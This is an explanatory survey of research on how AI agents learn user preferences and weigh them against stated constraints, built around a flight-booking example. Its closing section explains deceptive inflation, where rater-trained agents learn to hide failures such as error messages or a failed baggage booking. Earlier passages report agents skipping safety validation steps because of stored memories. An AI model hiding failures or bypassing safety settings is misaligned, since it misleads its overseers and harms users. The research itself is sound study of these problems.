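In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) object that a single reward function mixes up what a robot must do with what the user would like. A robot that helps someone cook must pass the ingredients in the recipe, whoever the cook is, but how often it opens the cupboards on the way is a matter of taste. They therefore have the robot learn only the preferences, as soft constraints, and assume that designers already know the requirements.

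In the experiment, a simulated robot set a table. Simulated users could have preferences about three things: whether cupboards and similar storage units ended up open or closed, how many of these units the robot used, and the order of the subtasks. Each user compared ten pairs of complete trajectories from a PDDL3 planner. A neural network then predicted all three preferences from the ten choices.

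One comparison often involves several preferences. In one trajectory, the robot might close the cupboards and serve snacks before setting out dishes, while in the other it does neither. If the user picks the first trajectory, either difference could be the reason. Narcomey and colleagues therefore trained some of their networks to predict a probability for each possible preference instead of a single answer.

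They compared the networks with a simple method of elimination, which discards every set of preferences that contradicts any of the ten choices and picks at random from the rest. This is how often each method got all three preferences right, using a network trained on slightly noisy choices:

| Randomness in the user's choices | Elimination | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 68% |
| Slight | 53% | 65% |
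| Typical | 7% | 22% |
| High | 6% | 17% |

Elimination works best if users never make a mistake, but one wrong answer can rule out the user's true preferences. The network is less affected by mistakes, but at the level of randomness that Narcomey and colleagues call typical, it still got at least one preference wrong in nearly four out of five cases.

The experiment stopped at predicting the preferences, so it doesn't show how good the resulting plans would be. The method also treats all preferences as equally important. It could learn that Ana dislikes dawn flights but not that avoiding one is worth €100 to her, and a planner needs that number to weigh the preference against the fare.

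### Learning how someone breaks down a task

A hierarchical task network describes how to carry out a large task by dividing it into smaller ones. Each way of dividing a task is called a method. *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2010) gives each method a probability. In its travel example, the user makes a trip by train with probability 0.8 and by bus with probability 0.2. Hitchhiking would reach the same destination, but this user hates it and no method includes it, so the planner never considers it. The probability of one way of deriving a plan is the product of the probabilities of the methods it uses, and more probable plans count as more preferred.

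The learner sees only sequences of actions, so it has to invent the subtasks itself. It treats actions as words and plans as sentences, and looks for a grammar that could have produced them:

1. It finds the pair of neighbouring actions that occurs most often and replaces it with a new symbol, which stands for a subtask.
2. If a symbol often repeats several times in a row, it adds a rule that allows any number of repetitions.
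3. It continues until its rules can derive every plan from one top-level task.
4. It gives the rules random probabilities and finds the most probable derivation of each plan. It then sets each rule's probability to the share of times that the derivations used it, and repeats this step until the numbers settle.

Suppose one traveller buys a ticket, gets on a train and gets off, while another buys a day pass and gets on and off three times. The learner combines getting on and getting off into one subtask, a ride. It then learns that a trip is a purchase followed by one or more rides.

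The learner has trouble with conditional preferences like Ana's, which depends on the price difference. Li and colleagues point out that their networks cannot directly express conditions such as "if in Europe, prefer trains to planes". In their experiments, the learner reduced the description of a purchase, including its seller, place and price, to the single word "buy". A booking agent would therefore need separate actions for dawn flights and later ones to tell them apart. Ana would also struggle to check the result, because a learned rule may show only that S₄ consists of S₁ and S₂.

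Multiplying probabilities also makes a plan less probable with every extra use of a repetition rule, so the network cannot represent a traveller who wants as many stops as possible.

### Correcting for plans the user could not carry out

The frequencies in a user's record reflect what was possible as well as what the user wanted. Li and colleagues give the example of a poor graduate student who would rather travel by car but usually walks. Their correction requires the agent to know which options were available each time. Suppose a traveller made ten trips:

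| Trips | Plane | Train | Bike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only plane and train available | 3 | 1 | – |
| Only train and bike available | – | 5 | 1 |
| Simple total | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Corrected weights | 15 | 5 | 1 |

When planes were available, the traveller chose them three times as often as trains. A learner that only counts trips would still rank trains first, because the traveller took the train most often overall. To combine the two sets of trips, the method multiplies the numbers in the first row by five, so that both rows give the train a weight of 5. It then predicts that, with all three options available, the traveller will fly 71% of the time.

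This reasoning assumes that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available, as they do in the Boltzmann model. It also assumes that which options are available has no effect on what the person wants. This second assumption can easily be false. For example, a bike is usually an option only for short trips, and the traveller may like cycling only when the trip is short.

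Li and colleagues tested the correction with simulated users whose least preferred plans were most often available. The learner then predicted which of two plans the user would prefer, scoring 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With 550 examples of package deliveries, the correction raised the average score from 0.342 to 0.847. In a gold-mining task with more repetition, it raised the score from 0.605 to 0.706.

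The correction would not always help Ana. If one set of options contains another, the method treats the two situations as similar and adds up the choices. If only a dawn flight was available for a trip, the method would therefore count her as having chosen it over a later one, although she had no alternative. The tests did not cover this case, because every simulated user had at least two options.

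### Does it help to put the preference into words?

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference-based Planning, that tests whether household agents plan better if they first state what they have inferred about the user. It covers 290 preferences: 75 about single actions, such as how full to fill a glass, 135 about where things belong, and 80 about the order of tasks. Each of its 5,000 cases gives the agent three demonstrations, then an incomplete instruction in a new simulated home. In one case, the demonstrations show someone putting fruit on a bed and other objects elsewhere. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, then had to put away a grape, a pencil and a banana, and wrongly put all three on the bed.

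The main results cover the preferences about placement and order. Xu and colleagues measured error by the edit distance between the agent's plan and a reference plan, counted in actions. The reference plans had about 16 actions on average for placement and 36 for order. These are the errors for GPT-5.5:

| Source of the preference | Placement | Order | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans directly from the demonstrations | 6.1 | 21.9 | 14.0 |
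| States the inferred preference, then plans | 2.4 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Receives the true preference, then plans | 0.1 | 9.8 | 5.0 |

Stating the preference first nearly halved the error. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is inferring preferences rather than planning with them. That is clearly true for placement, where GPT-5.5 made almost no errors once it had the true preference. For order, nearly half of the error remained even with the true preference, so planning was still difficult.

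As with edited drafts, a small edit distance can hide a mistake that matters to the user. After watching someone wash fruit before cutting it, Gemini 3.1 Pro often left out the washing step, an omission that changes only a few actions.

Much of the improvement came from making the models think about preferences at all. The prompt for planning directly from demonstrations didn't mention them. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues asked two models to work out the preference silently and write only the plan. Gemini's error fell from 16.6 with the direct prompt to 10.1 with silent consideration, and to 8.4 when it wrote the preference down. Llama 3 8B's error fell from 23.3 to 18.7 and then to 17.6. Silent consideration therefore provided about four-fifths of the gain for both models. Stating the preference didn't help EILEV, a model designed to learn from first-person video, whose error was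 23.0 either way. It identified only 36% of preferences correctly, so it usually planned with the wrong one.

GPT-5.5 named the right preference in 85% of cases with demonstrations and 50% without them, but the difference depended on the type of preference. Without demonstrations, accuracy fell only from 92% to 82% for placement, which a model can often guess from common sense (food belongs in the fridge, for example), but from 78% to 19% for order. The models chose from a list of all possible preferences, which is easier than describing a new user's habits without one.

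Xu and colleagues also tested the models both in the room used for the demonstrations and in new rooms. In new rooms, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 95% to 92% for placement and from 87% to 78% for order. Gemini's fell from 66% to 63% for placement and from 68% to 52% for order. Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's smaller losses to language, which leaves out details of the room, but both models had to name the preference in words. The more obvious difference is that Gemini watched video, while GPT-5.5 read a log of the actions and descriptions of the scenes, so it never had to recognise an object in an unfamiliar room.

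All the homes were simulated, and the experimenters chose the relevant demonstrations for the agent. Ana's agent would first have to find the relevant bookings in her history.

### Rules that carry over to other tasks and models

A preference written as a sentence can be useful to agents other than the one that wrote it. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) tested this in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* with CLIPR, a system that keeps a short numbered list of rules for each user. CLIPR reads some example requests without the answers, finds attributes on which the options differ, such as the temperature of a drink, and asks the user about them. It then writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold."

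Later, the user accepts or corrects each decision. If accuracy drops unexpectedly, CLIPR can ask another question and propose a change to the rules. It makes the change only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions it has made since the last change. This check protects good rules from a confusing answer. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, CLIPR accepted 8 of 33 proposed changes. But Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences are stable. If Ana changes her mind, the check could reject a correct rule because most of the decisions it uses reflect her old preference.

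They compared CLIPR with CIPHER, which learns from edits, and with a method that asks questions but keeps the conversation instead of turning it into rules. These are the average shares of correct choices across language models, with simulated users:

| What the agent keeps | Kitchen requests | Tidying a home | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (CLIPR) | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| The conversation | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
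| Descriptions learned from edits (CIPHER) | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |

The methods also gather information differently, so the form of storage may not explain the whole difference. Hyk and Saisubramanian then gave one model's rules, unchanged, to other models. Many sets of rules still worked, and some models did better with another model's rules than with their own, though the results varied by model and task. Ana could therefore keep her rules if she switched to a different assistant.

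Thirty people aged 18 to 30 also tried the methods on kitchen decisions. On familiar kinds of task, CLIPR, which keeps rules, chose correctly 84.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the method that kept the conversation. Both methods also did well on tasks with new objects or outside the kitchen, where CLIPR scored 87.3% and the other method 85.3%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

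Rules are easier for people to check, and 29 of the 30 participants agreed that theirs were accurate. Condensing a conversation into rules can still introduce mistakes. In one example, a user asked the agent to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR wrote "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch". Under that rule, a user who ate lunch at noon and wanted coffee at 1 pm would get the wrong drink.

### Why an agent can have a preference and not follow it

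Even an accurate sentence helps only if the agent acts on it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, studied this with coding agents and the corrections that one user had made over about two months. For example, the user had told an agent to clean up its debug files before stopping. Zhou and colleagues chose 19 later tasks with 29 preferences to check, left the preferences out of the requests, and supplied them to six models in different ways:

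| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Records retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit conditions and checks | 70.1% |

The agents ignored nearly half of the preferences even when they were given the relevant rules. Some repeated a rule in their plan but did not follow it. Others treated the rule as less important than finishing the task. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap.

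Chen and Paracha (2026), in *Leto*, found a similar gap in conversations. An agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, followed an earlier preference only 3.3% of the time when it had the full history. With each of several memory systems that supplied selected information instead, it did so in 32% to 64% of the cases where the preference seemed to be present. A program judged whether the preference was present by matching words, so some apparent failures may be cases where it was missing or garbled.

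The rules that worked best for Zhou and colleagues specify when they apply, what evidence to examine and what counts as a violation. For example, a rule about debug files applies to tasks that may create files, and its checker inspects the final workspace for leftovers. Their system, TellOnce, writes these checks automatically and tests each one on three to nine invented examples. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. If the labels disagree, TellOnce revises the check or keeps the rule as plain guidance. During a task, TellOnce can block an action or ask the agent to revise its work, up to three times for each user message.

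The 16-point improvement over relevant rules as text could come from the clearer conditions or from the checking. A second experiment comes closer to separating them by using the same library of learned rules with and without the checks. Three simulated users corrected the agents during training and gave no corrections in the tests. ClawArena is a collection of tasks in changing information environments, and the travel tasks come from a benchmark called MemoryArena. These are the shares of responses that violated at least one preference:

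| Tasks and model | No memory | Relevant rules as text | Rules with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

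Checking reduced violations by about 16 percentage points on ClawArena but by less than 3 on travel planning, where the written rules had already prevented most of them. For the two GPT models, the improvement on travel was smaller than the variation between simulated users. An agent like Ana's may therefore benefit more from learning good rules than from an elaborate checker, but a check before payment could still be worthwhile because a wrong booking is expensive to undo.

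A preference can also be kept as numbers, so that the agent doesn't rely on the language model to follow a note. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) stores these numbers on the user's device. In the simplest version, a table records how often the agent tried each option and how often the user was satisfied. The option with the best record becomes the default, and the language model only identifies the kind of request and checks whether the user has named a different option. In simulated tests of choosing between tools, this approach made fewer mistakes than agents that put memories in the prompt. A success count is hard to misread, but it doesn't record why Ana rejected a flight, and it starts from zero for an untried option.

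### Writing a check that keeps the preference soft

For Ana's flight, the agent could combine several of these forms. The sentence lets her correct the preference, the €100 lets the planner compare fares, and a check before payment catches a plan that fits neither. TellOnce's simplest checks run as ordinary code and only handle rules without conditions or exceptions. Ana's preference depends on the price of the alternatives, so checking it would require a language model or a special program written by a developer.

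A check that fails every departure before 8:00 turns Ana's dislike of dawn flights into a prohibition. A better check fails a dawn flight only if the search also found a later one that meets her stated constraints and costs less than €100 extra. The checker therefore needs the search results as well as the chosen flight. If it has only the booking page, it cannot determine whether Ana had an alternative and should report the result as unknown.

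## What happens when a learned preference meets a stated constraint?

Suppose fares have gone up since Ana last flew to Lisbon. The agent finds two flights that arrive before her meeting, one at 10:00 for €320 and one at 6:00 for €280. She capped the fare at €300, but her past bookings suggest that she would pay about €100 to avoid a dawn start. The learned preference therefore favours the 10:00 flight, which costs only €40 more but exceeds her cap.

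In the earlier worked example, Ana's utility was −price/50, minus 2 for a departure before 8:00. The 10:00 flight therefore has a utility of −6.4 and the 6:00 flight −7.6. The agent's choice between them depends on how it combines these utilities with the cap.

### Three rules for combining them

A weighted sum treats the cap as one more cost. The agent picks the plan with the highest value of

r(ξ) − λ · over(ξ)

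where over(ξ) is 1 if the plan costs more than €300 and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty. With λ = 1, the 10:00 flight scores −7.4, which still beats −7.6, so the agent breaks the cap. It books the 6:00 flight only if λ is more than 1.2, the equivalent of €60.

A designer could set a larger penalty, but no fixed penalty is large enough for every booking. The penalty has to exceed the gap between the best plan that breaks the constraint and the best plan that respects it, and this gap changes with the options. If the only flight under €300 left at dawn and had two long stops, the gap could be 5 instead of 1.2. Errors in the learned weights can also widen it. If Ana has never taken a dawn flight, maximum entropy IRL without a prior can give early departures a weight large enough to override any penalty.

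With a hard filter, the agent removes every plan that breaks a stated constraint and ranks the rest by *r*. It books the 6:00 flight no matter how much it predicts Ana will dislike the early start. A wrong estimate of *r* can still lead the agent to choose a poor plan, but only from those the constraints permit. If every plan breaks a constraint, the filter returns nothing.

An agent can rank plans by a strict order of priority, called a lexicographic order, comparing them on the most important criterion first and using the next one only to break ties. Ana's agent could first require arrival before the meeting, then minimize any overspend, and only then consider *r*. This rule always returns a plan, though the plan may break the cap.

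| Flights available | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 2 | Hard filter | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €320 at 10:00, €280 at 6:00 | €320 | €280 | €280 | €280 |
| €360 at 10:00, €310 at 6:00 | €360 | €360 | None | €310 |

Strict priority suits requirements that a plan either meets or breaks, but it works badly for matters of degree. If "as cheap as possible" took strict priority over departure time, the agent would put Ana on a dawn flight to save €1.

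The hard filter is usually the best of the three when the agent can reach its user. Its empty result in the second row is useful because Ana has not agreed to spend €310 or €360, and the agent should ask which she prefers before it pays for either.

### Finding out why no plan works

*AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) describes a system by Hao and colleagues that uses a language model to translate a user's request into formal constraints. A program called a solver then either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or proves that none exist. If none exist, the solver returns a group of constraints that cannot all hold together. The language model then looks for more evidence and proposes a change, which the user accepts or rejects. This process repeats until a plan exists.

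The solver checks a trip only against the constraints the language model wrote. If the model encoded Ana's €300 limit as excluding baggage, the solver would approve a trip that costs her €340 with baggage.

A solver also can't tell which constraint the user would rather give up. Suppose no flight is direct, under €300 and in time for the meeting, but dropping any one of these conditions leaves a flight. Ana would probably accept a stop before she would miss the meeting, and nothing in the formal constraints indicates this. Kurmaz tested whether agents can work it out from conversation, using simulated car buyers. In one set of 40 tasks, no car meets all four of the buyer's requirements, but giving up any one of them leaves at least one car. Each requirement has a hidden weight, and the agent should give up the one with the lowest. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

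| Method | Returned a car | Gave up the least important requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Solver-style repair | 100% | 10% |
| Compares requirements in pairs | 100% | 12.5% |
| Weighs all requirements after the conversation | 100% | 40% |
| Weighs each requirement as the buyer answers | 85% | 55% |

The solver-style method did worse than giving up a requirement at random, which would be right 25% of the time. Kurmaz explains that the method makes the smallest change that works, which need not be the change that matters least to the buyer. Over all the tasks and models, the best score for any method was 66%. The models had only 8 or 9 billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably infer the buyers' priorities better. But with an error rate of one in three, an agent should show Ana the possible compromises instead of picking one.

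Strong models have become good at noticing impossible requests. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 267 travel requests that have no solution because a named hotel or other item does not exist, no flight serves a required route, or the budget is too low. An agent got credit only if it declined and named the right cause. GPT-5.6 did so for 97.0% of these requests.

### When the instruction is the mistake

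These methods assume that the €300 cap is exactly what Ana wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues challenged this kind of assumption in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, and it may be wrong in others. They therefore treat the written reward function r̃ as evidence about the true one, *r*:

P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(α · V(r̃, r))

Here V(r̃, r) is the value, judged by *r*, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in the environment the designer had in mind. This is the Boltzmann model again, but the options are the instructions a person might give. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each candidate *r*.

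In one example, a designer who hasn't considered lava writes rewards for a robot that crosses grass and dirt. Those rewards work equally well on grass and dirt whether lava is harmless or disastrous, so they are no evidence of which is true. If the robot later meets lava, it should remain uncertain about the lava and plan a route around it.

Ana may have typed the €300 cap when flights cost between €150 and €200. It could be her employer's limit or a rough guess at a price she didn't expect any flight to reach. At the fares she had in mind, both would lead to the same bookings. Now the flight she would like costs €320, and her words hardly help the agent tell which kind of cap she meant.

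A request can also be too permissive. *PACE* (2026) is a dataset of requests that look reasonable but conflict with facts about the user stored elsewhere. The assistant has to find those facts. For example, Ana might ask for a Thursday evening flight when her calendar shows that her daughter has a school concert then.

This argument does not justify ignoring instructions. Uncertainty about lava makes the robot more careful, and the careful choice for Ana is the 6:00 flight, which is acceptable under either reading of the cap. At worst, she loses some sleep. The agent has only estimated her dislike of early starts, from perhaps thirty bookings, and an agent that is free to reinterpret any instruction can nearly always find a reading that fits what it has already inferred.

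### When to ask

The agent can compare following the cap, overruling it and asking. If the cap is a rough guess, Ana is €60 better off on the 10:00 flight. Suppose that if it is her employer's limit, breaking it causes her trouble worth €300, so she ends up €240 worse off. The table gives her expected gain compared with simply booking the 6:00 flight, before subtracting the cost of interrupting her:

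| Probability that the cap is a guess | Overrule the cap | Ask first | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −€225 | €3 | €3 |
| 50% | −€90 | €30 | €30 |
| 80% | €0 | €48 | €48 |
| 95% | €45 | €57 | €12 |

The last column compares asking with the better of the other two choices. An answer is worth most at 80%, where the agent has good reason to doubt the cap but a mistake would cost enough to cancel the expected gain. Even at 95%, asking is better than overruling her if the interruption costs her less than €12.

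The agent should follow the price cap without asking when it is nearly sure that the cap is firm, and ask when breaking it looks attractive. If it can't reach the user, it should keep to the cap, or hold the 10:00 seat if the airline allows that for free. The question should present both options and explain that the only flight within her cap leaves at 6:00, while the 10:00 flight is €20 over. The agent can use her answer to settle this booking and to learn more about the cap and her dislike of early starts.

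### Scoring constraints and preferences separately

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of hard constraints, such as dates and budget, and a list of soft preferences, such as pace and walking distance, for each of 153 simulated planning conversations. The lists gain and lose items as the traveller changes the request. At each turn, the agent first has to choose correctly among writing a plan, asking for clarification and reporting that no solution exists. Programs then score its plans against each list. The agent receives a profile of the traveller, so it must apply the preferences but needn't infer them from behaviour.

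Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, scored 0.90 on hard constraints and 0.64 on soft preferences. Across all 18 models, scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.90 on hard constraints but only from 0.57 to 0.66 on soft preferences, so models that were much better at following constraints were hardly any better at following preferences.

Pace was the main problem. Gemini scored 0.39 on comfort and pace, and 99% of its valid plans were too dense, allowed too little rest or had tight transitions. That rate may be so high partly because the rules were strict, but the faults resemble what the museum lover complained about in his itinerary.

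Qi and colleagues score nine aspects of a travel plan using fixed rules, without a language-model judge. A request may identify the kind of traveller, such as someone with children, without listing the facilities they need. A table lists the facilities each kind of traveller needs, and a program checks whether the bookings provide them. GPT-5.6, the best of 15 agents, failed on these unstated needs in 53.7% of the tasks that had any. Its next most common failure was scheduling journeys that take longer than the time allowed, at 13.3%. It produced a completely correct plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks, and the median agent did so for 6.6%.

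The needs in this test are shared by a whole group of people, so an agent can meet them through general knowledge. Behavior2Trip requires an agent to learn what one person likes from their behaviour, which is a separate skill.

Qi and colleagues use two rules for the budget. To show how far a plan exceeds it, they give the plan a diagnostic score of exp(−4x), where *x* is the fraction overspent. A €320 flight under a €300 cap would still score 0.77. But the main result counts a task as solved only if every score is exactly 1, so any overspending fails the task.

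### Constraints that come out one at a time

Users often mention a constraint only after they see a plan that breaks it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation in 307 household tasks. An agent might have to remove wrinkles from a suit without knowing that the home has no iron (a world constraint) or that the user is uneasy about tools that produce high heat (a user constraint). In the main setting, each task has about 20 hidden world constraints and 22 hidden user constraints.

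The agent proposes a plan and learns which constraints it broke, then tries again with everything it has learned so far. The task ends when a plan satisfies all the constraints, when the agent runs out of turns, or when two consecutive plans break only constraints the agent already knows about. For a plan to succeed, three language-model judges must also find it feasible, physically plausible, effective and safe.

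Avoiding everything the user objects to can leave a plan that no longer does the job. GPT-5, the most accurate of ten models, found a plan that satisfied every constraint in 89.6% of tasks, but its accuracy was 67.75%. In about a fifth of all tasks, its plan obeyed the constraints but was not good enough.

Even after learning about a constraint, models sometimes broke it again. Averaged over the ten models, this happened 0.50 times per task for user constraints and 0.30 times for world constraints, such as a missing iron. In each turn, the plans ran into nearly three times as many user constraints as world constraints. Models therefore had more chances to break a user constraint again, so the higher rate does not show that they take user constraints less seriously. GPT-5 repeated both kinds of violation about equally often, at 0.20 per task.

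These repeated violations involve constraints the user has already stated, so preventing them is a separate problem from inferring unstated constraints. An agent can avoid repeating a violation by saving each objection as it arrives and checking every new plan against the saved objections.

### When a request contradicts a habit

Ning and colleagues tested conflicts between a user's history and the current situation in iPrefBench, their set of incomplete phone tasks. Claude Opus 5, which carried out 91.6% of the required actions but completed only 47.7% of tasks, made 69.4% of the user-dependent decisions correctly. Some of the tasks contain one of three complications:

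- The instruction contradicts the habit. The agent should follow the instruction.
- The habit has changed. Most of the user's past flights were in window seats, but all the recent ones were in aisle seats. The agent should follow the recent pattern.
- The usual choice is unavailable. The agent should tell the user, and then choose an alternative that suits them or stop if none does.

Agents made worse choices for the user in the first two situations than in the benchmark as a whole, although they carried out the required operations about as well. When the usual choice was unavailable, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions, and every agent got more of the details that only the user could supply. Agents seem to ask more readily when something stops them, such as a sold-out restaurant, than when they have to notice the uncertainty themselves. Each situation appears in only 10 to 13 tasks,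 so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

The agents generally asked users too few questions. Each task had an average of 0.89 details that only the user knew, but the agents asked between 0.08 and 0.35 times per task. In one failure, an agent had to book a round trip without being given dates, and it accepted the dates the app had already filled in. In other cases, Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, mentioned the option of asking in its reasoning but then guessed.

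Ning and colleagues then added a step in which the agent had to look for gaps and ask about them before it started. The results for Claude Sonnet 5 were:

| | Asks when it chooses | Asks before starting |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 53.8% |
| Necessary details it asked about | 25.7% | 85.0% |
| Share of its requests that were necessary | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Questions per task | 0.24 | 1.37 |

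The extra step helped a lot, but more than half of what the agent asked for was now unnecessary. Agents given more of the user's history, by contrast, asked fewer unnecessary questions but did not get better at noticing what the history left out.

### Applying a preference where it doesn't belong

Over-personalisation means applying a learned preference where it is irrelevant, outdated or overruled by the current request. If Ana books a flight for her father, who gets up at five, her dislike of dawn departures should not affect the booking. A memory system may still retrieve the stored preference because it and the request are both about flights.

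Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested whether models can ignore such a note when it is irrelevant. In their benchmark, RPEval, a model sees a request and a stored preference and decides whether the preference should determine the answer, contribute to it or play no part. For example, a user who likes music with a strong beat asks for something to fall asleep to. When the preference was irrelevant, people correctly ignored it 86% of the time. The four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12%. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the smallest model scored lowest on this measure. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

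The proposed remedy, RP-Reasoner, considers several things the user might mean. For each one, a language model estimates how closely the actual request resembles what the user would have written if they had meant that. For example, someone who wanted a lively song would probably not have mentioned sleep. The model also estimates how likely each meaning is given the user's preferences, and the system picks the meaning with the best combined rank. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for a plain prompt. Simply reminding the model to check whether each preference applied did worse than the plain prompt, at 13%.

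*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with questions of fact. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of them correctly. With each of seven memory systems, it answered between 56% and 63% correctly, because it often followed something the user had once believed or liked. A booking agent with this fault might tell Ana that her favourite airline is the most punctual one when the statistics show otherwise.

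The same researchers tried two simple instructions. Telling agents to use memory only when appropriate helped some systems when a memory contradicted the evidence, but reduced accuracy by 13 to 21% on tasks where the agent should have used the memory. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse on average with every memory system tested. The agents apparently needed a way to judge individual memories, which neither instruction gave them.

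A learned preference can lead an agent to take an unsafe action, not just give a bad answer. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless notes about a user's personality, such as impatience, and then assigned them professional tasks with safety settings. The agents often changed those settings, for example by skipping a validation step. Across six models, this kind of failure occurred in an average of about 39% of tasks without memory and 61 to 76% with it, depending on the memory system. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 5.1%, which does not match its detailed results.) If Ana's agent has noted that she hates waiting, it might skip the confirmation before a payment.

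A related test measured how often a memory from one part of the user's life influenced an unrelated task, and the results varied widely between models. GPT-5.1 failed in at most 2% of cases, while the small Qwen3-8B failed in more than 70%. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *PersonaMem-v3* that adding a memory module increased over-personalisation in some models and reduced it in others.

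Zhang and colleagues' remedy, MemGate, is a small neural network between the memory and the language model. It reduces the parts of each note's embedding that do not suit the request, so unsuitable notes rank lower in the memory search and the language model is less likely to see them. With GPT-4o mini and OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, MemGate reduced failures caused by unrelated memories from 27.0% to 3.5%. The score on a general memory test rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8, so the filter did not reduce failures by discarding useful notes too.

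A filter like this controls which preferences reach the agent, but it doesn't enforce constraints. If Ana has told the agent always to ask before paying, a program should block each payment until she approves it, even if the agent has noted that she is impatient.

### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Most of these results come from users simulated by language models. Simulated users stand in for people because hundreds of conversations with each of a dozen agents would take people far too long, and because a written profile gives every question a correct answer.

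Ning and colleagues instructed their simulated user never to volunteer information. They inspected its replies to four agents and found that 96.6% matched the profile and answered exactly what was asked. This shows that the simulation follows its script, but not that real people would behave the same way. If a real agent asks Ana about a suitcase, she may add that she can't leave before 8:00, which would make the agent's failure to ask about times matter less. She may also give a vague answer or ignore the fifth question.

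The simulated histories are also tidier than real ones. Where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, iPrefBench revised the data until it supported a clear one. Jiang and colleagues started instead from more than a million anonymised social media events, and in nearly 64% of these the person skipped a post. A skip may mean that the person dislikes the topic or is only in a hurry. Even in this dataset, a language model wrote most of the users' profiles and conversations.

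Qiu and colleagues ran their flight recommendation task with both real people and simulated users. Every model was less accurate with people, but untrained models started out well with them, because real travellers' tastes varied less than those of the simulated users, who had every combination. A simulation can therefore overstate how well an agent learns and understate how well a sensible default works.

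Comparisons between methods may hold up better than the scores themselves when real users replace simulated ones. With simulated users, Hyk and Saisubramanian's written rules scored 19 percentage points higher than a stored conversation on kitchen decisions. With real users, the difference was 14.5 points. This evidence covers only one pair of methods and a small group of young adults.

Simulated users are least convincing on matters of experience. Chen and colleagues had four language models rate how tired or rushed a traveller would feel, and used the median score. They acknowledge that a language model can't have these experiences and call testing with people a crucial next step. A constraint is easier to simulate, since a program can check whether €320 is more than €300 without any information about Ana.

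## Where does learning from feedback fall short?

Feedback records what a person thought of a plan, which can differ from how good the plan was for them. The person may not have seen everything the agent did, or may have judged a travel plan before taking the trip. A reward model adds its own errors, and training can push the agent towards plans that score well because of those errors. More comparisons of the same kind would reduce the errors but would not solve most of the problems below.

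### When raters see only part of the work

Agents do much of their work where raters cannot see it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it read. Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log that raters read. If raters are not suspicious enough of a log without errors, training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

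A booking agent could learn the same thing. Suppose it has to add a suitcase to Ana's booking on a website where half of all attempts fail. It can skip the suitcase, try to add it and report the result either way, or try to add it and report only a success. Adding the suitcase is worth 5 to Ana, and skipping it is worth 0. A failed attempt is worth −4 if the agent reports it, because the airline may have charged her anyway, or −5 if the agent hides it and she finds out at the airport.

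The rater reads only the agent's summary. If the summary does not mention a suitcase, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent never tried and a 20% chance that it is hiding a failure. The rater therefore values such a summary at −1.

| What the agent does | Average value to Ana | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the suitcase | 0 | −1 |
| Tries and reports the result | 0.5 | 0.5 |
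| Tries and hides failures | 0 | 2 |

Training on this rater's judgements favours hiding failures, although Ana is better off if the agent reports them. Training would favour reporting only if the rater suspected a hidden failure more than 80% of the time.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better to raters because they overestimate it more. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that raters don't underestimate it. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. If raters assume that a short report means little work, a booking agent may learn to send Ana a long log of every search.

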